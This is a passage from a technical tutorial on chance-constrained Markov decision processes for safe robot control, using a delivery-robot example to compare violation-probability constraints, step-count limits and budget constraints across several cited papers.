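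Missing memory is a separate source, and it disappears only when the policy can see the flag. Let the robot meet a crowd twice in each episode. Going through the crowd is a violation and saves one minute, and the owner tolerates violations in 50% of episodes. If the policy sees only the robot's position, it goes through with probability x the first time and y the second, independently. It then saves x + y minutes on average, with a violation probability of

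1 − (1 − x)(1 − y).

A robot that doesn't see the flag does best within the limit by choosing x = y ≈ 0.29, which saves 0.59 minutes on average. A robot that sees the flag can go through with probability ½ the first time and then repeat whatever it did. This saves one minute on average with the same violation probability, because a second violation in the same episode doesn't increase that probability.

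Of the policies that depend only on position, "always go through" saves 2 minutes with a 100% probability of violation, and "never go through" saves 0 minutes with a 0% probability. The midpoint, saving 1 minute with a 50% probability of violation, requires either the flag or a coin tossed once per episode.

Schmid and colleagues suspect a similar gap in controllers that choose a whole sequence of inputs in advance, and suggest that mixing several such sequences could close it.

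### Finding the policy with a Lagrange multiplier

For large problems, Schmid and colleagues use the Lagrangian. They minimise an operating cost, which amounts to maximising a return. With the final flag as the cost, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (E[f_{T+1}] − δ).

For a fixed λ, the best policy follows from a backward recursion on the state and the flag:

V_{T+1}(s, f) = −λf,

Vₜ(s, f) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′, max(f, I(s))) }.

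This is an ordinary MDP, so a deterministic policy solves it.

The flag doubles the state space but does not double the work. After a violation, no later action can change the penalty λ, so the best continuation is the one with the highest return, whatever λ is. The algorithm computes that continuation once. For each new λ, it repeats the recursion only for safe states with the flag at 0.

The search over λ works because a larger penalty never leads to more violations. Let π be optimal for λ and π′ for a larger λ′, with violation probabilities p and p′. Then

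J(π) − λp ≥ J(π′) − λp′  and  J(π′) − λ′p′ ≥ J(π) − λ′p.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ′ − λ)(p − p′) ≥ 0, so p′ ≤ p. The algorithm can therefore use bisection. It starts with the interval from 0 to

(highest return − return of the safest policy) / (δ − lowest possible risk),

tries the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the right value. At the end it has two deterministic policies, one slightly too risky and one safe enough, and it tosses a coin between them at the start of each episode so that the overall violation probability is exactly δ.

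Schmid and colleagues prove that the return of this mixed policy falls short of the optimum by no more than a bound that starts at a quarter of the starting interval's length and halves with each round. In a simulated navigation task with a required safety of 60%, the algorithm reduced its error bound to 10⁻⁶ in 20 rounds.

The proof that nothing better exists is geometric. Each policy is a point, with its violation probability on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis. Choosing at random which policy to run gives a weighted average of the policies' points, so the mixed policies cover the convex hull of the deterministic ones. Any point on the edge of this hull can be reached by mixing at most two deterministic policies. The upper edge is concave, so each of its points lies on a line that has the whole hull on or below it. The slope of that line is λ, and the recursion finds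 the policies whose points lie on it. Strong duality follows, which means that the lowest value of max_π L(π, λ) over all λ ≥ 0 equals the best return within the limit.

The theorem assumes that the action set is compact and that transitions and costs vary continuously with the action. Finite problems meet these conditions. The theorem also requires a finite optimal λ, which exists if some policy with finite operating cost has a violation probability strictly below δ. When δ is the lowest achievable violation probability, a continuous problem may have no such λ, because for every finite λ there can be a slightly riskier policy that lowers the operating cost by more than it raises the penalty.

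*Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* replaces the bisection with two linear programs whose unknowns are the values Vₜ(s, f). The first also treats λ as an unknown and finds its optimal value. Its values can be wrong at states that do not affect the value at the start, so the second program holds λ at its optimal value and corrects the values everywhere. In one test, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target with probability 60%. Among the policies optimal for that λ, the safest succeeded in 64.0% of runs at an operating cost of 13.57, and the lowest-cost one succeeded in 51.7% at 10.45. Choosing randomly between the two with the right probabilities gave exactly 60% at 12.55.

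All these figures apply to a coarse model with 121 positions and 12 actions. The conversion and the optimisation were exact for this model, but the model itself only approximates the original, continuous system. In simulations of that system, the same mixed policy reached the target in only 55.8% of runs.

### The robot's coin

The delivery robot is small enough to do by hand. For a given λ, the short route is worth 10 − 0.10λ and the long route 6 − 0.01λ. The starting interval for the bisection runs from 0 to (10 − 6)/(0.05 − 0.01) = 100. At λ = 50 the long route wins by 5.5 to 5, and at λ = 25 the short route wins by 7.5 to 5.75, so the right value lies between them. The routes tie when

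10 − 0.10λ = 6 − 0.01λ,  that is, λ = 4/0.09 ≈ 44.4.

Any mixture of the two routes is then optimal for the Lagrangian, and the constraint determines which mixture to use. Setting 0.01 + 0.09p = 0.05 gives p = 4/9, so the robot takes the short route in four out of nine episodes. Its expected return is 6 + 4 × 4/9 ≈ 7.78.

We can check directly that there is no duality gap. With the constant λδ included, the two routes are worth 10 − 0.05λ and 6 + 0.04λ. The larger of these is lowest at λ = 44.4, where both equal 7.78, the best expected return possible under the 5% limit. The multiplier is also the rate at which the expected return rises as the limit is loosened, so allowing violations in 6% of episodes instead of 5% would raise it by about 0.44. This rate is the same for any limit between 1% and 10%. Above 10% it is zero, because the robot can already take the short route every time.

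### Tossing a coin in every state

In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) consider policies that flip a coin at every step to choose between two actions. Both the actions and the odds depend on the current state. They prove that such a policy can be optimal among all policies that depend only on the current state, but under a different constraint, which requires that whenever the current state is safe, the next T states are all safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

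This condition applies anew at every safe state, so it requires no record of earlier violations. It also explains why two actions are enough. If the agent continues optimally, each action in a given state has an expected return and a probability of staying safe for the next T steps, which together define a point in the plane. Randomising between actions adds the points on the lines between these, as it did for whole policies, and any point on the edge of the resulting figure is a mix of at most two actions.

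The theorem assumes that the set of actions is compact and the reward is continuous. The next state must be a continuous function of the state, the action and a random disturbance with a probability density. The function that separates safe from unsafe states must also be continuous, and the worst of the next T states must have zero probability of lying exactly on the boundary. For δ = 0, the paper proves that a deterministic policy suffices.

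For the delivery robot, this constraint can be stricter or looser than the owner's. It is stricter if T covers the rest of the delivery. A robot that takes the short route after the coin toss soon reaches a point where it is still safe but cannot turn back and has a 10% risk of a violation ahead. The 5% limit applies at that point too, so the robot can never take the short route. With T = 10, the constraint is looser, because a policy could have a 5% chance of a violation in each of ten successive windows, and about 40% of the 100-step episodes would then contain a violation.

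The paper's practical version is closer to the coin toss of Schmid and colleagues. It trains several policies under different limits, then solves a small linear program to choose two of them and fixed odds for each. The program averages the returns and safety probabilities of whole policies, which is exact if the agent tosses the coin once per episode. The published algorithm tosses it at every time step, which can change the result. For the robot that meets a crowd twice, one fair toss per episode between "always go through" and "never go through" gives a violation in 50% of episodes, while a new toss at each meeting gives 75%.

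Shen and colleagues tested the idea on a point that must reach a goal past dangerous regions. At a violation rate of 17% over 1,000 simulated runs, a deterministic policy had a mean reward of 0.87 and the flipping policy 1.83. The deterministic policy always took a detour, while the flipping policy sometimes cut through the gap between the regions and offset the risk by taking a wider detour at other times. Above a violation rate of about 22%, the deterministic policy could also use the gap, and the flipping policy's advantage disappeared.

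The paper also reports tests on Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, with limits on expected cost. Flipping helped only over ranges where the reward grew faster and faster as the limit was relaxed. This matches the paper's theory, because a straight line between two points on such a curve lies above the curve.

### What a ban on randomness costs

An owner may not want the delivery robot to choose its route at random. If it must always take the same route, only the long one satisfies the limit, and the expected return falls from 7.78 to 6. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* gives a smaller example, with one decision and a required safety probability of 25%. One action has zero cost but is always unsafe, and the other has a cost of 1 and is safe half of the time. Choosing each action with equal probability meets the requirement at an expected cost of 0.5, and Schmid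 and colleagues find this policy uniquely optimal. A deterministic policy can meet the requirement only at a cost of 1.

The loss is smaller when the task itself offers many separate choices. Suppose that each delivery goes to one of three equally likely addresses, each with its own shortcut:

| Address | Return gained by the shortcut | Violation probability of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9% |
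| B | 5 | 8% |
| C | 4 | 7% |

The other routes carry no risk, and the limit is again 5% over all deliveries, so the violation probabilities of the shortcuts the robot uses can add up to at most 15%. The best deterministic policy uses the shortcuts to B and C, for an average gain of 3. A randomized policy can instead always take the shortcut to A, take the one to B in three quarters of the deliveries there, and never take the one to C, which raises the average gain to 3.25.

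If the policy can randomise, the problem is easy for any number of addresses. The robot ranks the shortcuts by gain per unit of risk and uses them in that order until it reaches the limit, randomising only over the last one. For a deterministic policy, this becomes the knapsack problem of choosing items with the highest total value without exceeding a total weight. That problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. But a deterministic policy that follows the ranking and leaves out the last, partly used shortcut loses at most that shortcut's gain divided by the number of addresses. With a hundred similar addresses, the loss would be negligible. Schmid and colleagues also observe that no mixing is needed where the trade-off between return and safety is strictly curved.

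Constraints other than limits on probability also lead to hard problems. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, notes that finding the best deterministic policy under a limit on expected cost was already known to be NP-hard. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses the knapsack problem to show hardness, even with a single state and two actions, when the running cost may never exceed a budget in any possible episode.

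McMahan shows that an algorithm can still get arbitrarily close to the best deterministic policy under an expected-cost limit, in time polynomial in the problem size and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. This settled a question that had been open for almost 25 years. The method adds to each state the return that the agent still has to collect. At every step, the agent chooses an action and divides this required return among the possible next states so as to minimize expected cost. Rounding the required returns keeps the number of cases manageable.

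The same paper calls chance constraints provably inapproximable, but that result does not apply to the delivery robot. The hardness result concerns a limit on the probability that an accumulated cost exceeds a budget, where the agent may have to keep track of a huge number of possible totals. A rule about entering unsafe states needs only the flag, which turns it into the expected-cost problem that McMahan's method covers.

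*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm with a guarantee for the harder version. The algorithm matches the best return but may exceed both limits by ε, so the cost exceeds B + ε with probability at most δ + ε. It assumes the costs are not too large relative to the size of the problem. Without the ε allowance, the problem is NP-hard, even for policies that may randomise.

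### Policy gradients and the indicator

Most learning algorithms for robots adjust a policy's parameters by gradient steps. In *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024) study a method that alternates between a step on the policy and a step on λ. They prove that the final policy, and not just an average over the run, approaches the best policy within the limits. To stabilise the search, they subtract (ω/2)λ² from the Lagrangian, where ω is a small constant.

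This extra term makes the method settle where the violation probability exceeds the limit by ωλ. With λ = 44.4 and ω = 10⁻⁴, the delivery robot would break the rule in 5.44% of episodes instead of 5%. The paper suggests training with a slightly stricter limit to compensate. A smaller ω also reduces the excess but slows learning. When ω shrinks along with the target error and the gradients are estimated from samples, halving the error takes roughly 16 to 64 times as many samples, depending on the problem.

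Montenegro and colleagues also let the user limit other measures of risk, including the expected value of an indicator that the total cost reaches a threshold. If each unsafe step costs 1 and the threshold is 1, that indicator is the episode indicator Z. But they prove convergence only for limits on expected cost, and warn that other measures may violate the proof's assumptions.

The jump in the indicator is harmless if the policy is random and its action probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters. The gradient then comes from the change in the probability of each episode, and the indicator only sets the weight of that episode. The assumption at risk is gradient domination, which requires that a policy with a small gradient also be close to optimal for the given λ. It can fail when the policy does not see the flag. For the robot that meets a crowd twice, the Lagrangian with λ = 1.5 is,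 up to a constant,

x + y − 1.5(x + y − xy) = 1.5xy − 0.5(x + y).

This is 0 at x = y = 0 and 0.5 at x = y = 1. Any small increase in x or y from the first point makes it worse, so gradient steps that start near that point never reach the second.

When the state includes the flag, the indicator is a sum of ordinary costs, and the Lagrangian is the expected return for an ordinary reward. Montenegro and colleagues cite results showing that gradient domination holds for any such reward when the policy has a separate entry for each state. Their theorem can therefore apply to the chance constraint, but training also has to visit the states in which the flag is 1. A robot that almost never enters the crowd gets almost no data on what to do after a violation, so the gradient for that choice is close to zero. One remedy is to start some training episodes with the flag already set to 1 and measure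 the violation probability only on the others.

For neural networks, the theorem requires only a weaker form of gradient domination, but leaves an error that depends on how well the network can represent the quantities involved. It is usually hard to check whether a particular network meets even this weaker condition.

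## Charging every unsafe step in place of every unsafe episode

The exact conversion charges an episode once, at its first violation. A common shortcut charges it at every unsafe step, which makes the total cost the number of unsafe steps in the episode:

N = Σₜ Iₜ.

A charge for each unsafe step depends only on the current state, so any method for constrained MDPs can use it without a violation flag. Mestres and colleagues trained their humanoid and drone controllers on a smoothed version of this cost because learning tended to stall when they used an indicator for the whole episode. However, this approach limits the expected number of unsafe steps rather than the probability of violation. The limit can be too strict, too loose or about right, depending on how long violations last and what value the engineer chooses for it.

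### The union bound and the size of the gap

An episode without a violation has N = 0 and Z = 0, and an episode with one has N ≥ 1 and Z = 1. So N is at least Z in every episode, and the same holds for the expectations:

P(violation) = E[Z] ≤ E[N] = Σₜ P(sₜ ∈ U).

This is the union bound, which engineers also call Boole's inequality. The size of the gap follows from the fact that episodes without a violation add nothing to E[N]:

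E[N] = P(violation) × m,  where m = E[N | violation].

The ratio of the expected count to the violation probability is therefore m, the mean number of unsafe steps in a violating episode. It equals 1 only if no episode has more than one unsafe step. For the delivery robot, m is 20 on the short route and 2 on the long one. If a fair coin picks the route, m is about 18, because most violating episodes then come from the short route. So m depends on the policy as well as the task, and it changes during training.

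### A limit that is too strict and a limit that is too loose

One way to use the step count is to keep the owner's tolerance δ as the limit and require E[N] ≤ δ. This keeps the violation probability at or below δ, since that probability can't exceed E[N]. Proposition 1 of Chen and colleagues states the result in terms of the share of steps that are safe. If the expected share in an episode of T steps is at least 1 − δ/T, the policy is (1−δ)-safe. For the robot's 100 steps and a tolerance of 5%, this condition requires an expected share of at least 99.95%.

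The other way is to require that at most a fraction δ of the steps be unsafe on average, E[N]/T ≤ δ. This fraction limit looks natural because both sides are percentages. But a violating episode has at most T unsafe steps, so N ≤ T·Z, and together with the union bound this gives

E[N]/T ≤ P(violation) ≤ E[N].

Chen and colleagues prove in a lemma that every policy that meets the count limit also meets the chance constraint, and that every policy that meets the chance constraint also meets the fraction limit. Some policies meet the fraction limit but not the chance constraint.

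Let p again be the probability that the robot takes the short route. The expected count is 0.02 + 1.98p, so the count limit of 0.05 allows p up to about 0.015. The fraction limit, which the robot's engineer chose at the outset, never restricts the short route.

| Constraint | Deliveries by the short route | Expected return | Deliveries with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation probability at most 5% | 44% | 7.78 | 5% |
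| Expected count at most 0.05 | 1.5% | 6.06 | 1.14% |
| Expected fraction at most 5% | 100% | 10 | 10% |

The count limit gives up nearly all of the return that the owner's tolerance makes possible. It can also rule out every policy. At a tolerance of 1.5%, the owner could send the robot along the long route, which is unsafe in 1% of deliveries, but the route's expected count of unsafe steps is 0.02, which exceeds the limit of 0.015.

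A policy exactly at the count limit violates the rule in a share δ/m of its episodes, and one exactly at the fraction limit violates it in a share δT/m. The count limit is accurate when m = 1, and the fraction limit is accurate only when m = T, so that every violating episode is unsafe at every step. With δ = 5%, T = 100 and violations that last five steps, the fraction limit permits a violation in every episode.

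Discounting weakens the guarantee of the count limit. Mestres and colleagues charge 1 − δ/T at an unsafe step and −δ/T at a safe one, and require the expected discounted total to be at most zero. Without a discount this is the count limit. With one, they prove that the violation probability is at most κδ, where

κ = (1 − γᵀ) / (T (1 − γ) γᵀ⁻¹).

For 100 steps and γ = 0.99, κ is about 1.7, so a target of 5% guarantees only that the probability of violation is at most 8.6%. For their humanoid's 500 steps, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, κ is about 30, so the bound on the probability is 3, which guarantees nothing. The paper notes that dividing the limit by κ restores the guarantee, but this makes the constraint much stricter. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they achieved in practice. Their evidence for that safety is the measured share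 of episodes with a violation, a measure that does not depend on the cost used in training.

### When the union bound is nearly exact

Ono and colleagues replaced the joint chance constraint with the count limit E[N] ≤ δ, proved by the union bound that any policy satisfying the new limit also satisfies the old one, and solved the resulting constrained MDP. They expected the new limit to be only slightly stricter, arguing that the gap between the two sides of the union bound is of order δ² if failures at different steps are independent.

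A short calculation shows why. Let pₜ be the probability that step t is unsafe. The sum of the pₜ counts an episode twice if two of its steps are unsafe, so subtracting the probability of every pair gives a lower bound on the violation probability. Under independence, the probability of a pair is pₜpᵤ, and the sum over all pairs is at most half the square of the sum of the pₜ. Hence

E[N] − E[N]²/2 ≤ P(violation) ≤ E[N].

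At E[N] = 0.05, the violation probability lies between 4.875% and 5%, so the loss is at most 2.5% of the tolerance. This percentage shrinks as the limit gets tighter, and is at most 0.05% when δ is 0.1%.

Ono and colleagues checked the loss on a path-planning task. A simulated vehicle had 50 steps to cross a 100 × 100 grid with five rectangular obstacles. It could move up to five cells per step, and a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 1.67 cells shifted it in each direction. Using the same map throughout, they computed a policy for each of three limits and simulated each policy 10,000 times.

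| Limit on E[N] | E[N] of the computed policy | Runs with a violation | Ratio m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.70% | 8.05% | 1.08 |
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.81% | 1.17 |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.06% | 1.5 |

Only the change from the second column to the third comes from the union bound. In the second column, the policies fall short of the limit mainly because they are deterministic.

The measured loss is small in absolute terms, and Ono and colleagues reasonably call it moderate. The table is weaker evidence that failures were independent. At the loosest limit, independence allows a gap of at most 0.38 percentage points, but the measured gap is 0.65, with a sampling error of about 0.27. The last row rests on about six violating runs, too few to estimate the ratio well. The first two rows do support the claim that a vehicle that hit an obstacle on this map rarely spent a second step inside one. This is plausible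 because the vehicle can move five cells at a time and is penalized again for every step it stays.

### Failures that persist

Many failures last for many steps. A delivery robot in the middle of a crowd at step 60 is very likely still there at step 61. If steps were independent, the risk at step 61 would stay at its usual few per cent or less even after an unsafe step 60. When the failure persists, that risk is close to 1, and the pairs of unsafe steps that the calculation above treated as negligible are about as common as unsafe steps.

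If an unsafe episode contains m unsafe steps on average, the expected count exceeds the violation probability by (m − 1) × P(violation). This gap is proportional to the violation probability, not to its square, so choosing a small δ no longer helps. With m = 20, a count limit of 5% keeps the true risk to at most 0.25%, and a limit of 0.5% keeps it to at most 0.025%, so the policy uses at most a twentieth of the tolerance in both cases. This explains how Ono and colleagues can find the loss moderate while Schmid and colleagues describe the same approximation as known to be conservative, especially over long horizons.

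The sum also depends on the length of a time step. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020) warns that the sum double-counts violations because it ignores the correlation between neighbouring states, and that shorter time steps make this worse. If a step lasts h seconds, the expected count is roughly the expected time in danger divided by h. The time in danger depends on the robot's motion, not on h, so halving h roughly doubles the count. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, point out that the sum goes to infinity as one adds points along the path, whatever the true collision probability.

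Suppose the engineer triples the delivery robot's control rate, so that an episode has 300 steps but the robot moves exactly as before. A bad delivery on the long route now has six unsafe steps instead of two, so the expected count rises from 0.02 to 0.06. No policy meets the count limit of 0.05 any more, although the long route is still unsafe in only 1% of deliveries.

Lengthening the time steps to tighten the bound is risky. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) describes how a calculation with too few points along the path misses collisions that happen between them and can underestimate the risk, although using too many points widens the gap between the bound and the true probability.

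Janson and colleagues describe how some planners combine the per-step probabilities as if they were independent. This keeps the result below 1 but doesn't remove the error. If each of the 100 steps on the short route is unsafe with probability 2%, this method gives a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, although the route is unsafe in 10% of deliveries.

A better estimate has to account for the dependence between steps. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) uses the joint distribution of the whole trajectory to derive upper and lower bounds on the risk. The upper bounds are considerably tighter than the union bound, and the lower bounds indicate how conservative the upper ones are. The method evaluates the risk of a given motion plan, so a planner still has to propose one.

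An ordinary constrained MDP can partly correct the overcounting by assigning a cost only when the robot enters the unsafe set. The cost is (1 − Iₜ₋₁) Iₜ, with I₀ = 0, and depends only on the previous and current states. Its total over an episode is the number of separate unsafe stretches, which is at least Z, so limiting the expected total to δ still keeps the probability of violation within the owner's tolerance. If each bad delivery contains a single unbroken unsafe stretch, the total equals Z, and tripling the control rate does not change the total. The cost overcounts only when the robot leaves the unsafe set and returns during the same episode, which the violation flag handles.

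### Correcting the limit

An engineer who wants to keep the step count can also tune its limit by training with a count limit, measuring the share of episodes with a violation, multiplying the limit by δ divided by that share, and training again. The delivery robot starts at a limit of 0.05, with violations in 1.14% of deliveries. The next limits are 0.22, 0.58, 0.82 and 0.88, with violations in 1.9%, 3.5%, 4.6% and 4.9%. The limit settles at 0.9, where the robot takes the short route in four out of nine deliveries, the same share as under the chance constraint.

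The union bound no longer guarantees that the violation probability stays within δ, because the limit on expected cost is now far above δ. The violation probability therefore has to be estimated from test episodes. Janson and colleagues give the relative error of such an estimate as roughly 1/√(nP), where n is the number of test episodes and P is the violation probability. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 2,000 episodes when P is 5%, and 100,000 when it is 0.1%.

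Their own planner works similarly. It finds a good path for a robot assuming no disturbances, simulates the robot following that path with disturbances, and counts the collisions. If there are too many, it enlarges all the obstacles by a common factor, and if there are fewer than the target allows, it shrinks them. Then it plans again. The size of the obstacles, like the limit on the step count, has no meaning of its own.

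Adjusting the limit can't correct every error, because counting unsafe steps may also rank policies in the wrong order. For example, the robot could have a third option, a narrow passage where it rarely enters an unsafe state but stays stuck there for a long time when it does.

| | Short route | Passage | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Episodes with a violation | 10% | 4% | 1% |
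| Unsafe steps in such an episode | 20 | 50 | 2 |
| Mean unsafe steps per episode | 2 | 2 | 0.02 |

The passage has the same expected number of unsafe steps as the short route and a lower return, so no limit on the expected count will lead an optimal policy to use it. Under the chance constraint, the optimal policy uses the passage for five out of six deliveries and the short route for the sixth, which gives exactly 5% violations and an expected return of 9.17. The best expected return from an adjusted count limit at 5% violations is still 7.78.

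### How much return the count limit can cost

Chen and colleagues bound the loss in their Theorem 1. Let Ĵ be the best return under the count limit and J* the best return under the chance constraint. Let λ̂ be the Lagrange multiplier of the count limit when it is written in terms of the fraction of safe steps. Then

Ĵ ≤ J* ≤ Ĵ + λ̂ δ (T − 1)/T.

The left inequality holds because every policy within the count limit also satisfies the chance constraint. The right inequality follows from loosening the limit on the unsafe fraction from δ/T to δ. The best return is a concave function of this limit, so it rises by at most its initial slope, λ̂, times the change in the limit. The loosened limit allows every policy that the chance constraint allows, so the best return under it is at least J*. The argument requires a family of policies that can represent any choice of action probabilities in each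 state.

On the robot with its original two routes the upper bound is very loose. One more expected unsafe step buys 4/1.98 ≈ 2.02 of return, which is λ̂ ≈ 202 per unit of the fraction. The theorem then gives

6.06 ≤ J* ≤ 6.06 + 202 × 0.05 × 0.99 ≈ 16.06,

and the true value is 7.78. The upper bound is higher than 10, the return that the robot earns if it ignores safety altogether. The straight line with slope λ̂ keeps rising after the real curve has flattened out at 10. One could stop the proof a step earlier and use the best return under the fraction limit as the upper bound, which is 10 here. That is still not informative, but it at least never exceeds what the robot can achieve.

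For long episodes the correction is about λ̂δ. Chen and colleagues observe that this suggests the two problems converge as δ approaches zero, and at δ = 0 they are identical, since a count of zero and a violation probability of zero mean the same thing. They caution that λ̂ depends on δ and may grow as the limit tightens.

Their Corollary 1 concerns the duality gap. Let D be the value obtained by maximising the Lagrangian over policies and then minimising over λ. For policies that depend only on the current state, they show that

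J* ≤ D ≤ J* + λ̂ δ (T − 1)/T.

The gap is zero when the state includes the violation flag, so the corollary matters for policies without the flag. The robot that meets a crowd twice could save 1 minute with the flag, which is the value of D, and 0.59 minutes without it, so the gap is 0.41 minutes. When the episode consists of just the two meetings, the corollary gives a close bound of 0.5. The bound rises to 49.5 when the same two meetings happen within an episode of 100 steps, although the gap is still 0.41.

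### Experiments on return and safety

The bounds give little information about a particular task, so the size of the loss has to be measured in experiments. Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of constraint in three settings.

In their navigation task, a point had to reach a goal on a 10 × 10 map with five obstacles within 20 steps, and the reward was minus its squared distance from the goal. They trained one set of policies with a fixed bonus for each safe step and another with a fixed bonus for each safe episode. They varied the size of the bonus and tested each policy on 500 episodes from random safe starting points. Among policies with the same measured share of safe episodes, those trained with the bonus for safe episodes generally had higher returns. A second version of the task, with one large obstacle, 100 steps and a much simpler policy, showed the same pattern.

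This design shows each policy at the safety it achieved, so a badly chosen limit does not affect the comparison and only the error in ranking remains. For perfectly optimised policies, the direction of the result is already known from theory, because no policy can have both a higher return and a higher share of safe episodes than one that maximises return plus a bonus for safe episodes. The experiment shows that the advantage persists when training is imperfect and the gradient of the safety probability is estimated from noisy samples.

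The second setting was a standard simulated lunar lander whose speed had to stay below 0.9 throughout the landing, with a target of 95% safe episodes. Chen and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested each result on 200 landings. Without a constraint, 84.3% of landings were safe. Constraining the number of unsafe steps raised this to 89.0%. Their simpler gradient estimator for the safety probability reached 93.3% with a similar return. A less noisy estimator reached 95.3%, with the least variation between runs and a return close to that of the unconstrained lander.

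A policy that satisfies the count limit for δ = 5% is safe in at least 95% of episodes, and usually in more. The figure of 89.0% therefore means that either the trained policy did not satisfy that limit, or the limit was the looser one on the fraction of steps. The shortfall does not measure the conservatism of the union bound in either case, because that conservatism would raise safety and lower return.

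The third setting was a pair of Safety Gym navigation tasks, one with a simple point robot and one with a simulated car. Chen and colleagues trained each method ten times and evaluated each policy five times.

| Method | Point: return | Point: safety (%) | Car: return | Car: safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.79 ± 5.15 | 80.59 ± 14.00 | 17.65 ± 2.93 | 79.88 ± 39.94 |
| Constraint on the step count | 5.63 ± 5.90 | 89.39 ± 14.43 | 7.85 ± 7.42 | 89.38 ± 29.81 |
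| Constraint on the probability | 6.76 ± 6.08 | 94.30 ± 5.34 | 14.62 ± 2.32 | 99.06 ± 2.02 |

The probability constraint gives higher mean return and higher mean safety in both tasks. For the point robot, the difference in return is about 1, with spreads of about 6, so it may well be due to chance. The difference in the car's return is much larger than its likely sampling error.

If the spreads in the car's safety figures are standard deviations, 39.94 is almost the largest possible for percentages with a mean of 79.88, so nearly all results must have been close to 0 or 100. These figures fit eight runs that were almost perfectly safe and two that were almost never safe. The figures for the step count fit nine safe runs and one unsafe run. The car's gain in safety may therefore reflect only one fewer failed run out of ten.

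The methods also differ in their algorithms, as well as in the constraint. The first two rows use DDPG, which learns a deterministic policy and an estimate of each action's value, and the second row adds a Lagrange multiplier. The third row uses Chen and colleagues' policy-gradient method. A fair test of the constraint would train the same algorithm once with each cost, as Chen and colleagues did in the navigation task.

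### When to count steps

Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps is better when harm accumulates with each one, as with wear on a machine or a dose of radiation. A limit on violating episodes would treat a brief lapse and an hour in danger alike. Ono and colleagues mention a 1977 study of water reservoirs that limited the expected number of failures. That suits a reservoir because a town suffers more from three months of water shortage than from one. When harm accumulates, the limit should be the amount of harm that is tolerable, such as a radiation dose or a number of dry months, and there is no reason for it to equal δ.

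The choice matters in the robot's example because it should reflect what the owner wants to avoid. If the owner cares most about whether a delivery frightens anybody at all, the passage is a good route with a 4% risk. If the owner cares about how long the robot blocks people's way, the passage is as bad as the short route and earns less reward.

The count and the episode indicator are equal when an episode can't contain a second unsafe step, either because it ends at the first violation, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's tasks, or because danger is possible at only one moment, such as a touchdown. The union bound is then an equality, and E[N] ≤ δ is the chance constraint. A limit on the fraction of unsafe steps is still wrong, because one unsafe step makes up only 1/T of an episode with a planned length of T steps. With T = 100, a 5% limit on that fraction would allow every episode to end in a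 violation. The count, the fraction and the indicator are all the same variable only when an episode has a single step.

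## When a violation means a total cost above a limit

A single step can break a rule about unsafe states, but many rules limit a total, such as the charge a battery can supply or the yearly radiation dose a worker may receive. A step breaks such a rule only if it uses more than earlier steps have left of the allowance. Let C = Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) be the total cost of an episode, and let d be the cost limit, which here means the total above which the episode counts as a violation. The chance constraint becomes

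P(C > d) ≤ δ.

In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) give the example of asking whether some travel plan has a probability above 0.9 of taking at most 15 hours. Minimising the expected travel time may give the wrong plan. They point out that someone who doesn't want to be late may do better to walk than to wait for the bus, even if the bus saves time on average.

The probability is again the expectation of a yes-or-no variable, 1{C > d}. This variable can be written as a sum of per-step costs only if the state shows when the total passes d.

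### The remaining budget

Suppose the delivery robot's owner now accepts up to 10 unsafe steps per delivery. Each unsafe step costs 1, so d = 10. At step 60 the robot could cut through a group of people, which would take four unsafe steps. If it has had three unsafe steps so far, the total rises to 7 and the delivery is still acceptable. If it has had eight, the total rises to 12 and the delivery counts as a violation. At step 60 the violation flag is 0 in both cases, so the robot can't use it to distinguish them.

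The state therefore needs the remaining budget b, which starts at d and falls with each cost:

b₁ = d,  bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ).

If costs are never negative, the budget never increases, so it can drop below zero only once per episode. A new cost that is 1 at that step and 0 at all others sums to 1{C > d} over the episode. The pair (s, b) has the Markov property, and the linear program and the Lagrangian apply to it as they did with the flag. The flag is the special case in which the step costs are indicators and d = 0, so the budget is either zero or negative.

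Haase and Kiefer note that there is no need to track costs above the limit, so for whole-number costs b takes d + 2 values: 0 to d, and one for "exceeded". The robot's budget has 12 values, which is manageable, but a limit of 10,000 euros counted in cents gives about a million.

This growth makes the general problem hard. A million takes only 20 binary digits to write down, so a table with one entry for each cent is exponentially larger than the description of the task. Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a chance constraint on reaching a target performance is NP-hard, but that an algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the magnitude of the numbers involved. Haase and Kiefer proved a stronger result for budgets: deciding whether any policy stays within the budget with a given probability is EXP-complete, which rules out any algorithm whose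 running time is polynomial in the number of digits. The problem is still hard when the plan is fixed and the agent has no choices. This hardness matters for budgets of money or energy measured finely, but not for a budget of ten unsafe steps.

### A table of violation probabilities

Costs that are not whole numbers make the remaining budget a continuous variable. Lu and Yi deal with this in a setting where the task also never ends and the learner does not know the transition probabilities. Their total cost is discounted, C = Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ), with each cost c(sₜ, aₜ) between 0 and 1. A later cost therefore uses less of the budget, but a violation counts in full whenever it happens.

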